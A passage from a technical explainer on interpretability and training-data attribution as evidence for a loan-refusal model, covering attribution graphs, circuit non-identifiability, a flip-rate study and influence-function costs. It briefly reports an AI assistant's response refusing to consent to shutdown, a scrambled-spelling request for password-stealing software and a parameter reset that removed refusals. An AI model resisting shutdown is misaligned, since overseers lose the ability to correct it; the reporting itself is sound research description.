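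a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to l

Here E and D are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with 235 active.

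The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. The team tested it on text where the research model's top guess was correct but made with less than 80% confidence. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model chose the same next token only half the time.

For each prompt, the team therefore added error terms to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also froze the attention pattern, and a rescaling step called normalisation, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because these changes guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the copy reaches the answer in the same way.

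### Drawing the graph

With attention and normalisation frozen, only multiplication and addition lie between one feature and the next. The strength of a connection, or edge, is then

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of the source feature on this prompt and wₛₜ is its effective weight, which combines all the direct routes from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Michael Jordan" feature has activity 5 and an effective weight of 0.6 on a "basketball" feature, and that a "Michael" feature has activity 2 and weight 0.4. Their edges are 3.0 and 0.8. If an error term adds 0.7, the basketball feature receives 4.5, of which 16% has no explanation.

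The full set of edges for one output token is an attribution graph, and it can contain millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, the team takes the absolute value of every edge, scales each feature's incoming edges to sum to 1, and adds up the strength of all paths to the output. Walker and Ewetz's CAGE applies nearly the same calculation to sentences. By default, the software keeps the features responsible for about 80% of the total influence.

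A smaller graph is easier to read but explains less. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from known sources instead of error terms. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

An analyst then labels each remaining feature by examining the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes, and sorts features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In the basketball graph, one route runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from the name to features about basketball.

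Much of the grouping and labelling of features depends on judgment. The "Michael Jordan" group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Even in simple addition, where researchers can check a feature on every possible pair of numbers, the team found that it had mislabelled several features when it relied on text examples alone.

### Checking the graph against the original model

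The graph describes the corrected copy, so the analyst has to check it against the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of a group of features and observed the effect on later features and the output. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the logit for "basketball", but had much less effect on the other group. This supports the two parallel routes shown in the graph.

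A second example used the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one route that calculated the last digit and others that estimated the size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted.

These tests are weaker than they sound, for reasons the paper gives. A feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to appear, because the test uses the same frozen attention as the graph, so only effects further along the chain are informative. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. A lawyer applying the but-for test wants to know what would have happened without the feature,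 and making its value negative does not show that.

Broader measurements gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. When the team disturbed both the original and the copy, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged considerably over further layers. A claim that one feature drives another nearby therefore deserves more trust than a long chain of such claims from the applicant's file to the decision.

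### What error terms and frozen attention hide

An error term has no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one test, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the graph showed features connected with refusal, but they could not be traced back to the request.

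Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph of a loan decision could have the same gap if it showed an "arrears" feature promoting "refuse" but not why the model had attended to the arrears instead of the applicant's savings. Later work has extended the graphs to attention by attributing each attention score to pairs of features, which adds many more edges to interpret.

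The graphs also omit inactive features by default. If something in the file fully suppressed a feature that normally promotes approval, that suppression could be the main reason for the refusal. The analyst would find it only by adding the feature by hand or by comparing the file with one the model approved.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper Anthropic published in March 2025, reported that the team's graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to how well a graph would explain a randomly chosen refusal.

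### The cost of one trace

Most of the computing cost comes before the first trace, from training a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that this would take about 210 hours on an H100, a common data-centre chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. At an assumed $3 per hour, that is roughly $600 and $11,500. The owner pays this once per model, and again after any update that changes the parameters substantially.

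Each graph then requires a backward pass, a calculation that runs through the model in reverse, for every feature whose incoming edges the analyst wants. A loan file of 2,000 tokens with 235 active features per token would have 470,000 active features, so the software has to trace the edges into only the most influential ones. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to image generators, set a limit of 1,000 backward passes per graph, which took about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU.

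People's time was the tighter limit in 2025. Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph also explains only one output token, so if the model writes a page of reasoning before it decides, the analyst needs graphs for many of those tokens. Shen and colleagues considered this too demanding and traced only a few tokens in each sentence, choosing those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.

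The bank also needs the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. If the bank uses a closed model over the internet, only the supplier can run the trace, so the bank has to negotiate for it.

### Tracing ordinary neurons

An analyst can avoid training a transcoder by building the graph from the model's own neurons. Ameisen's team had tried this and found that transcoders did substantially better on all the team's measures. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as those made of learned features. Tracing neurons also removes the error that comes from a transcoder's imperfect approximation of the model.

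The same researchers then automated the labelling in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The software scores each neuron by multiplying its activity by the output's sensitivity to that activity, and discards neurons below a threshold, by default 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. For each remaining neuron, it records which prompt tokens drove the neuron and which output tokens the neuron promoted. It groups neurons with similar records, and a language model writes candidate descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's scores from each description alone, and the software keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

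ADAG was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It found the same steps that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, in which the model first retrieves Texas and then Austin. The table shows the correlation between the real scores and those predicted from descriptions by people and by the software, averaged over eight groups of neurons.

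| What the description predicts | Written by people | Written by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompt tokens drive the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which output tokens the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison somewhat favours the software because the software used the same score to choose its best description. Some weak labels are also not visible in the averages. For the group that promotes "Austin", the software's description of the inputs scored 0.44, against 0.67 for the human one. Still, the method no longer requires the hours of reading that limited it in 2025. Two other limits remain, because ADAG also freezes attention and a person still chooses the number of groups.

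### How readable single neurons are

A graph of neurons is useful only if the neurons have meanings that someone can describe. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most do and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known counterexamples. Cammarata re-examined the cat-and-car neuron in the image model and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. In language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

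*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. The texts that activate this neuron look like a random mixture, and an automatic description of when it fires did not mention "John". An analyst who labels neurons only by the text that activates them could therefore misread a neuron that has a clear effect on the output.

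Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

The length of an explanation also depends on how many neurons it must include. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that few neurons matter on any one token. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts that vary by token raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,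 but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a complete account of one decision gets longer as models grow.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a complete account as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the past year the team has moved towards monitoring models and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, including recent security incidents. This work is closer to what a court or regulator needs because it starts from one event and a particular question about it.

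### Learning which components matter

A readable component may have had no effect on the output, so researchers also need a way to test whether an analyst has picked the right ones. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) does this with pairs of prompts that lead to different answers. In the loan case, one file could contain the arrears and the other a clean record. The tester keeps the k components that a method ranks highest at their values from the first file, and gives all the others their values from the second. If d(k) is the logit for "refuse" minus the logit for "approve", then

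faithfulness(k) = [d(k) − d(0)] / [d(all) − d(0)]

Suppose d is 2 for the real file and −2 when every component takes its value from the clean file. If keeping 5% of the components gives d = 1, their faithfulness is (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. The benchmark's score is the area under the curve of faithfulness plotted against the share of components kept, up to 100%.

The leading method in September 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learned its ranking of components through training. It starts with equal scores for all components. Each training step draws a random k, lets roughly the k highest-scoring components keep their original values, and adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the original answer. Components that matter in small circuits as well as large ones end up ranked highest. The method scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95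 for the next best.

A circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 is a strange result for a measure of fidelity. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a circuit that favors "refuse" far more strongly than the whole model does scores higher than an exact match. The paper points out this flaw and adds a second measure of how often a small circuit gives the original answer. On that measure, its method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component. The paper also reports that the weaker gradient methods rank MLPs very differently from the best methods, although they largely agree on attention.

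The rankings apply to a whole set of prompt pairs, so they show how a model usually handles arrears and may miss something unusual about one applicant. The method can also compare two versions of a model. When the researchers reset 1% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values from before instruction training, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while its score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. If a bank's model became stricter after an update, the bank might use the same approach to find the change responsible.

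### Why several accounts can fit one model

Suppose two separate chains of components in the loan model carry information from the arrears line to the word "refuse", and either chain is enough to produce the refusal. One analyst looks for a circuit that still produces the refusal when everything else is ablated, finds the first chain, and stops. A second analyst runs the same search and finds the other chain. A third looks for necessary components and finds neither chain, since removing one leaves the other intact. None of them has made a mistake, because the refusal is overdetermined inside the model, just as it was by the facts in the applicant's file.

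Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence fits several values of it equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that circuit explanations can have this problem. They trained networks on logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network did not help, because several algorithms matched the same network.

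More data would not settle such a disagreement, because the competing explanations all pass the tests. An analyst can rule some out by adding requirements, such as that the circuit must respond correctly when someone changes the input, but the answer then depends partly on which requirements the analyst chose.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much an analyst's choices affect the result. The study uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and a standard task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 32,491 connections between its components, and each analysis selects some of them as the circuit.

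Seven choices varied, and every option came from published software:

- the method for scoring connections
- the way to ablate a connection
- the altered prompts that supply replacement values
- the metric for judging a circuit
- the threshold that decides how large the circuit should be
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects the sample of prompts

Mahale fixed the plan in advance. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279, no circuit met the threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into the kind of claim a provider might include in its Annex IV documentation. The claim stated whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers and how widely it was distributed.

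The flip rate F is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different claims. If N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that lead to claim c,

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers". The sum is 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42, and N(N − 1) is 10 × 9 = 90, so F = 1 − 42/90 = 0.53. The modal share, the share of analysts who make the most common claim, is 0.6. More than half of all pairs of analysts can therefore disagree even when a clear majority makes the same claim.

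In Mahale's study, F was 73.2%. The most common claim, found in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is widely distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, found in 28.5%, was the contradictory claim that it is concentrated in a few components and mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

The disagreement between circuits would be harmless if they still did the same job, so Mahale compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were right about equally often, but often on different prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement).

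Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. The table gives the flip rate under several restrictions.

| Analyses compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All, full claim | 73.2% |
| Same metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| All, claim names only the layers | 57.3% |
| Circuits of equal size, full claim | 27.5% |
| Circuits of equal size, claim names only the layers | 27.1% |
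| Random circuits of equal size, full claim | 42.3% |

When circuits of the same size are compared, real ones differ from each other less than random ones do, so they contain information about the model. But in more than a quarter of pairs, the two circuits still locate the behaviour in different layers. Standardising the metric reduced the differences more than standardising any other single choice, though most of them remained.

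The headline figure probably overstates how often competent analysts would disagree. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits barely beat guessing between the two names, and a careful analyst would reject them. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same claim, but this agreement means little because random circuits of that size also never disagree with one another. At 2,000 connections, the flip rate was 57%.

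The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. The study also does not test attribution graphs, which involve their own choices of method. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of single-layer ones. The single-layer version showed a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. Two experts who chose different transcoders would show a court different diagrams of the same computation.

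### A test for filing such evidence

Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a claim based on a circuit only if nearly all defensible analyses lead to it. The provider would list every analytic choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publish the program that converts circuits into claims. It would then run the whole set and calculate the modal share π*. For a tolerance α, the claim passes if

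π* ≥ 1 − α

The study considers tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require 95%, 90% and 80% of analyses to agree. GPT-2's 41.1% agreement is too low for all three. The least detailed statement Mahale tested, a choice between two claims about which part of the input mattered, also falls short, with 72.9% of analyses agreeing on the most common answer. The provider would also have to report F and the proportion of analyses that produced no circuit.

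The test is practical because a regulator would not have to decide which method is best. Expert witnesses could also be asked how many other reasonable settings they tried and what they found. But the provider draws up the list of choices and could leave out options that lead to awkward results, so someone independent would have to review the list. A vague claim also passes more easily than a precise one. For example, "Several layers contributed to the decision" would probably reach 100% without giving the applicant any useful information.

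Under the loosest tolerance, a claim passes if eight of ten analysts agree, even though 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts (36%) then disagree.

Current tracing methods would have the most trouble meeting the rule about the program. Mahale requires fixed, published code and excludes language models, because their own variation would mix with that of the circuits. Neither hand-labelled attribution graphs nor ADAG's descriptions meet this condition. A provider could instead file a narrower claim that code can check, such as that suppressing a listed set of neurons lowers the probability of refusal by at least 0.3. Other analysts might prefer a different set of neurons, but anyone with the model could repeat the intervention and check the claim.

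## Estimating which training data shaped the output

Circuit tracing takes the model's parameters as given. A trace can show that the applicant's postcode raised the probability of refusal, but it doesn't explain why the model learned to respond to postcodes. Training-data attribution addresses that question by estimating how one output would differ if the developer had trained the model without certain examples.

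To state this exactly, give every training example a weight that multiplies its loss, the number that measures how badly the model predicts that example. A weight of 1 keeps the example and a weight of 0 removes it. Let θ(w) be the parameters that training would produce with weights w, and let f be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "refuse" on this applicant's file. The effect of removing a set of examples S is then

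Δ(S) = f(θ(w with 0 for every example in S)) − f(θ(w with 1 for every example))

Suppose f is −0.11 for the real model and would have been −1.20 without 5,000 old loan decisions. Those decisions then raised the probability of refusal from 0.30 to 0.90.

The direct way to measure Δ(S) is to retrain the model without S. Each training run of a large model costs millions of dollars and measures Δ for only one set. A court might conceivably order one retraining in a dispute over one publisher's archive, but nobody could retrain the model separately for each of several billion passages to find out which ones mattered.

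Retraining on the same data with a different random seed produces different parameters, so it is also unclear which model to compare with. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that most earlier methods therefore predict how a new model would behave on average. They propose "single-model" attribution instead, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples so that only the weights on the examples vary. The applicant's refusal came from one particular model, so a but-for test needs single-model attribution. The average is more relevant to whether the developer's way of training tends to produce discriminatory models.

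### The influence function

Influence functions, which come from statistics, avoid retraining by calculating how the output responds to a tiny change in one example's weight. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the derivation. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z. Training on N examples finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss

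J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum, θ(ε), the slope is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of J. The output changes at the rate at which the parameters move multiplied by its own sensitivity to them, so

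influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, because each example has a weight of 1/N in the average.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the loss gradient ∇L, the direction in parameter space that makes the model predict the example worse. The minus sign reverses this, giving the direction in which extra weight on the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. The same push moves the parameters a long way in directions where J is flat, but barely moves them where J curves steeply, because there the rest of the data holds them in place. The output gradient ∇f measures how much the output changes as a result. An example therefore scores highly if it pushes the parameters in a direction in which they can move and to which the output is sensitive.

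### A worked example with three numbers

A simple example is a model with a single parameter θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 9 with the loss ½(z − θ)² for each number z. Training sets θ to the mean of the three numbers, 4. We want to predict what θ would have been if the 9 had been left out of training.

The loss gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The Hessian is 1, because each example's loss has a second derivative of 1 and J averages them. The output is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5, and with ε = −1/3 the formula predicts

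4 + 5 × (−1/3) = 2.33

Refitting gives the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The true fall is 2.5, and the formula found only 1.67 of it.

The error arises because the formula extends a straight line from the starting point, while the true path bends. With extra weight ε on the 9, the minimum is at

θ(ε) = (4 + 9ε) / (1 + ε)

The slope of this curve is 5 at ε = 0 but 11.25 at ε = −1/3. Removing the 9 eliminates its effect on θ and also a third of the loss's curvature, which limits how far θ moves. The formula doesn't account for the lost curvature, so it underestimates the change. For the mean of N numbers, the formula gives (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is 67% for three numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. The error is therefore tiny for one document in a large corpus, but it can be larger when someone removes a large part of the corpus at once.

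A more serious problem for large networks is that the derivation assumes training reached a single best set of parameters. A large network has many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace it with G + λI, where G is a better-behaved approximation of the curvature and λ is a small constant called damping. The score then instead approximates how the finished model would shift if someone changed the example's weight while keeping the parameters and predictions close to their current values. The calculation therefore doesn't support a supplier's claim that the score shows what would have happened without the document.

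### EK-FAC and the first large-scale use

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Grosse's team made the calculation possible for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest model it had been applied to was an image model with 300 million.

The approximation EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores interactions between layers. It approximates each layer's curvature by combining two smaller tables, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature table would have 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million between them. Inverting the combination requires inverting only the small tables. The eigenvalue correction then adjusts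 the result to match how much real gradients vary in each direction.

To save more work, the team included only the MLP parameters and treated attention as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 on a very small model.

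Even after solving the curvature problem, the analyst needs a gradient for every training passage she wants to score. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much computation as training the model. Grosse's team tried two ways to reduce it. One used a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidate passages for each output, but this would miss passages that express a similar idea in other words. The other scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens and compared each gradient with many outputs at once, so each gradient had to be computed only once.

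The scans showed that influence is concentrated, but not in a handful of documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. An influence score of 1 means adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. No passage scored that high for any of the eight outputs plotted, and scores above 0.1, which correspond to a rise in probability of about 10%, were rare. A claim that the model would not have produced its answer but for one document will therefore usually fail, even when the answer depends heavily on the training data as a whole.

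In one test, Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) examined a response in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages, including one about bishops in colonial America, merely shared words with the response, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with a crew that is about to leave. English passages also influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the response, and this influence was stronger in larger models.

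These results describe models before any fine-tuning, but the assistant that wrote the responses was a larger, fine-tuned model. The results help explain how the assistant became able to produce such a response, but not why it produced that response rather than another. The latter may matter more for a loan decision, because fine-tuning could have affected how strictly the model applied the policy.

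### Keeping a sketch of every gradient

EK-FAC as Grosse's team used it has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of outputs. Another approach is to compute them once, compress them and keep them. TRAK, introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a table P of random numbers, which turns billions of values into a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. The formula becomes

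influence ≈ −(P∇f)ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (P∇L)

and every part of it is now small. The analyst can then answer a new question by compressing one output gradient and searching a database.

But for a model with 8 billion parameters and sketches of 4,096 numbers, P itself would take up 128 TB. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoGra, a method that avoids this. LoGra compresses the numbers entering each layer to 64 values and the gradients at the layer's outputs to another 64, then combines them into 64 × 64 = 4,096 values per layer. The tables needed for this take up about 1 GB.

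Choe's team compared how long EK-FAC and LoGra take on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of text. Attributing 256 outputs with EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on an A100, an older data-centre chip. At the speeds they measured for LoGra, computing the sketches takes about 59 hours and only has to be done once. Comparing the sketches with the 256 outputs takes less than two hours.

Unusual passages with very large gradients often get the highest raw scores, so the team divided each score by a measure of the passage's influence on itself. This makes the list more useful for finding relevant documents. But an adjusted score no longer estimates the effect of removing the passage, so an expert witness should say whether she is reporting raw or adjusted scores.

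### Following the path of training

The methods described so far use only the finished model. Others use the history of its training, which matters because an example can have a large effect when the model first trains on it and almost none by the end of training.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DATTRI-LLM*, survey several of these methods. TracIn looks at checkpoints, copies of the parameters that the developer saved during training. At each one it measures whether the training example and the output pull the parameters in the same direction, and it adds up the results:

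TracIn score = Σ ηₜ ∇L(output, θₜ) · ∇L(example, θₜ)

where ηₜ is the learning rate, the size of the training steps at checkpoint t. The score is positive if training on the example made the output more likely.

TracIn does not account for how later training alters an earlier change. In plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies a small earlier change by about 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the curvature in that direction. If ηλ is 0.01, 37% of the change remains after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. In a direction with almost no curvature, nearly all of the change remains. SOURCE divides training into segments and estimates how much of each example's effect remains after the later ones. It needs several checkpoints and an estimate of the curvature in each segment, so it requires considerably more computation.

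MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, removes the approximation. Each training step updates the model's state using the weighted examples in that step's batch. MAGIC works backwards from the output through the whole training run. At each step, it calculates how sensitive the output was to the model's state, and uses this to calculate how sensitive the output was to the weight of each example in the batch. An example's score is the sum of its sensitivities across all the batches it appeared in. One backward pass scores every training example, and the predicted effect of removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their scores.

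Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function, and in their tests it predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly. The derivative is exact, but MAGIC still extends the same straight line, so it would also predict 2.33 for the numbers 1, 2 and 9.

MAGIC requires training to be repeatable and "smooth", meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the output. Many standard ways of training are not smooth, although developers can often modify them. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. A supplier that wants to use MAGIC should therefore choose a suitable recipe before training starts.

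A backward pass takes about as much compute as training the model, and MAGIC requires one for every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the compute needed when there are many outputs to explain. Because derivatives add up, a single pass can start from a weighted mixture of outputs. The paper's two algorithms choose a small number of mixtures and estimate each output's scores from the results. MAGE is designed to match MAGIC's scores as closely as possible, and SPELL to predict how removing data would change each output. The paper tests both on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. This could help an auditor examining a thousand refusals, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants a single refusal explained.

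### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels, introduced in 2022, estimate the influence of training examples by retraining. The analyst trains many models on random subsets of the data, records the output of each, and fits a linear model whose weights are the examples' scores, much as ContextCite does with sentences in a prompt. To explain another output, she runs it through the same trained models and fits new weights. The fit uses the real effects of training on different data, so it needs no assumptions about curvature or smoothness. But the method takes many complete training runs, which limits it to small models and small fine-tuning jobs.

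### Training the model on its own output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a training passage influenced an output by measuring how training on the output changes the model's predictions of that passage. The method trains two copies of the model, one for ten small steps that make the generated text more likely and the other for ten that make it less likely. A passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

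The influence formula suggests why this might work. The Hessian is symmetric, so if the output and the training example both enter as losses, swapping them doesn't change the result. To a first approximation, if training on a passage would make the output more likely, training on the output would make the passage more likely by the same amount.

The method scores the corpus without computing a gradient for each passage, and it can show which words in a passage changed most. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", one small model wrote that the civilisation was "centered on the city of Rome". The passage the method ranked first was from Wikipedia and contained those words. However, the score is an absolute difference, so it cannot show whether a passage made the output more or less likely. A highly ranked passage that favoured approval could therefore mislead an auditor looking for the cause of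 a refusal.

Attributing each output also requires two passes over the entire corpus. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so the two passes take about two thirds as much computation as training on the corpus once. The researchers tested the method on GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens or fewer and describe it as impractical for industrial models.

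### Searching for copied text

Searching the training corpus for the words in the output takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches trillions of tokens within seconds. It uses an index that works like an alphabetical list of every position in the corpus to find long stretches of the response that appear there word for word, then shows the documents that contain them.

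An OLMoTrace match shows that the output repeats part of a passage in the training data, but not that the passage caused the output. The model might have produced the same words without that document, perhaps because it learned them from another copy or because the phrase is common. A document can also influence an output without sharing any wording with it, as the scene with Hal did. Searching for the one-word output "refuse" would return an enormous number of documents and no information about the decision. OLMoTrace is most useful when the copying itself is in dispute, as it often is in copyright cases.

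### What attribution costs

Llama 3's developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, that is about 7.3 billion sequences. If the supplier keeps one gradient sketch of 4,096 numbers for each, at 2 bytes per number, it needs

7.3 billion × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 60 TB.

At the storage price Choe and colleagues quote, $0.03 per terabyte per hour, this would cost about $16,000 a year. But that estimate allows only 4,096 numbers for the whole model, while LoGra keeps that many for each layer it tracks. LoGra's sketches of a billion tokens took up 3.5 TB, so 15 trillion tokens would need about 52,000 TB at the same rate. The team's figures imply sequences of about 512 tokens, so using 2,048-token sequences would reduce the total to about 13,000 TB, or $3.4 million a year. A supplier that quotes a low storage cost may be keeping much less information about each passage.

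Computing the gradients costs more than storing the smallest sketches. Liu and colleagues built dattri-LLM, a library that runs several attribution methods, and measured its speed on four H200 chips. With compressed EK-FAC, it processed 83.9 sequences per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter model, with 512 tokens in each sequence. The table's estimates for 15 trillion tokens are based on these speeds and an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour.

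| Model size | Sequences per second on four chips | Chip-hours for 15 trillion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 390,000 | $1.6 million |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 5.8 million | $23 million |

With a thousand chips, the smaller model would take about 16 days and the larger one about eight months. These estimates are rough because each speed test covered only 512 sequences and included some fixed overhead that would matter less in a long run. The library can save compressed gradients for later questions, so a supplier would not necessarily have to repeat the full computation for every dispute.

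Liu's team also timed several methods on a much smaller task, attributing 64 outputs to 512 training sequences of 128 tokens on one B200 chip.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, compressed | 15 seconds | 50 seconds | 2 minutes |
| EK-FAC, full | 17 seconds | 7 minutes | 57 minutes |
| SOURCE | 14 minutes | 7.8 hours | Not enough disk space |
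| MAGIC | 21 minutes | Not enough memory | Not enough memory |

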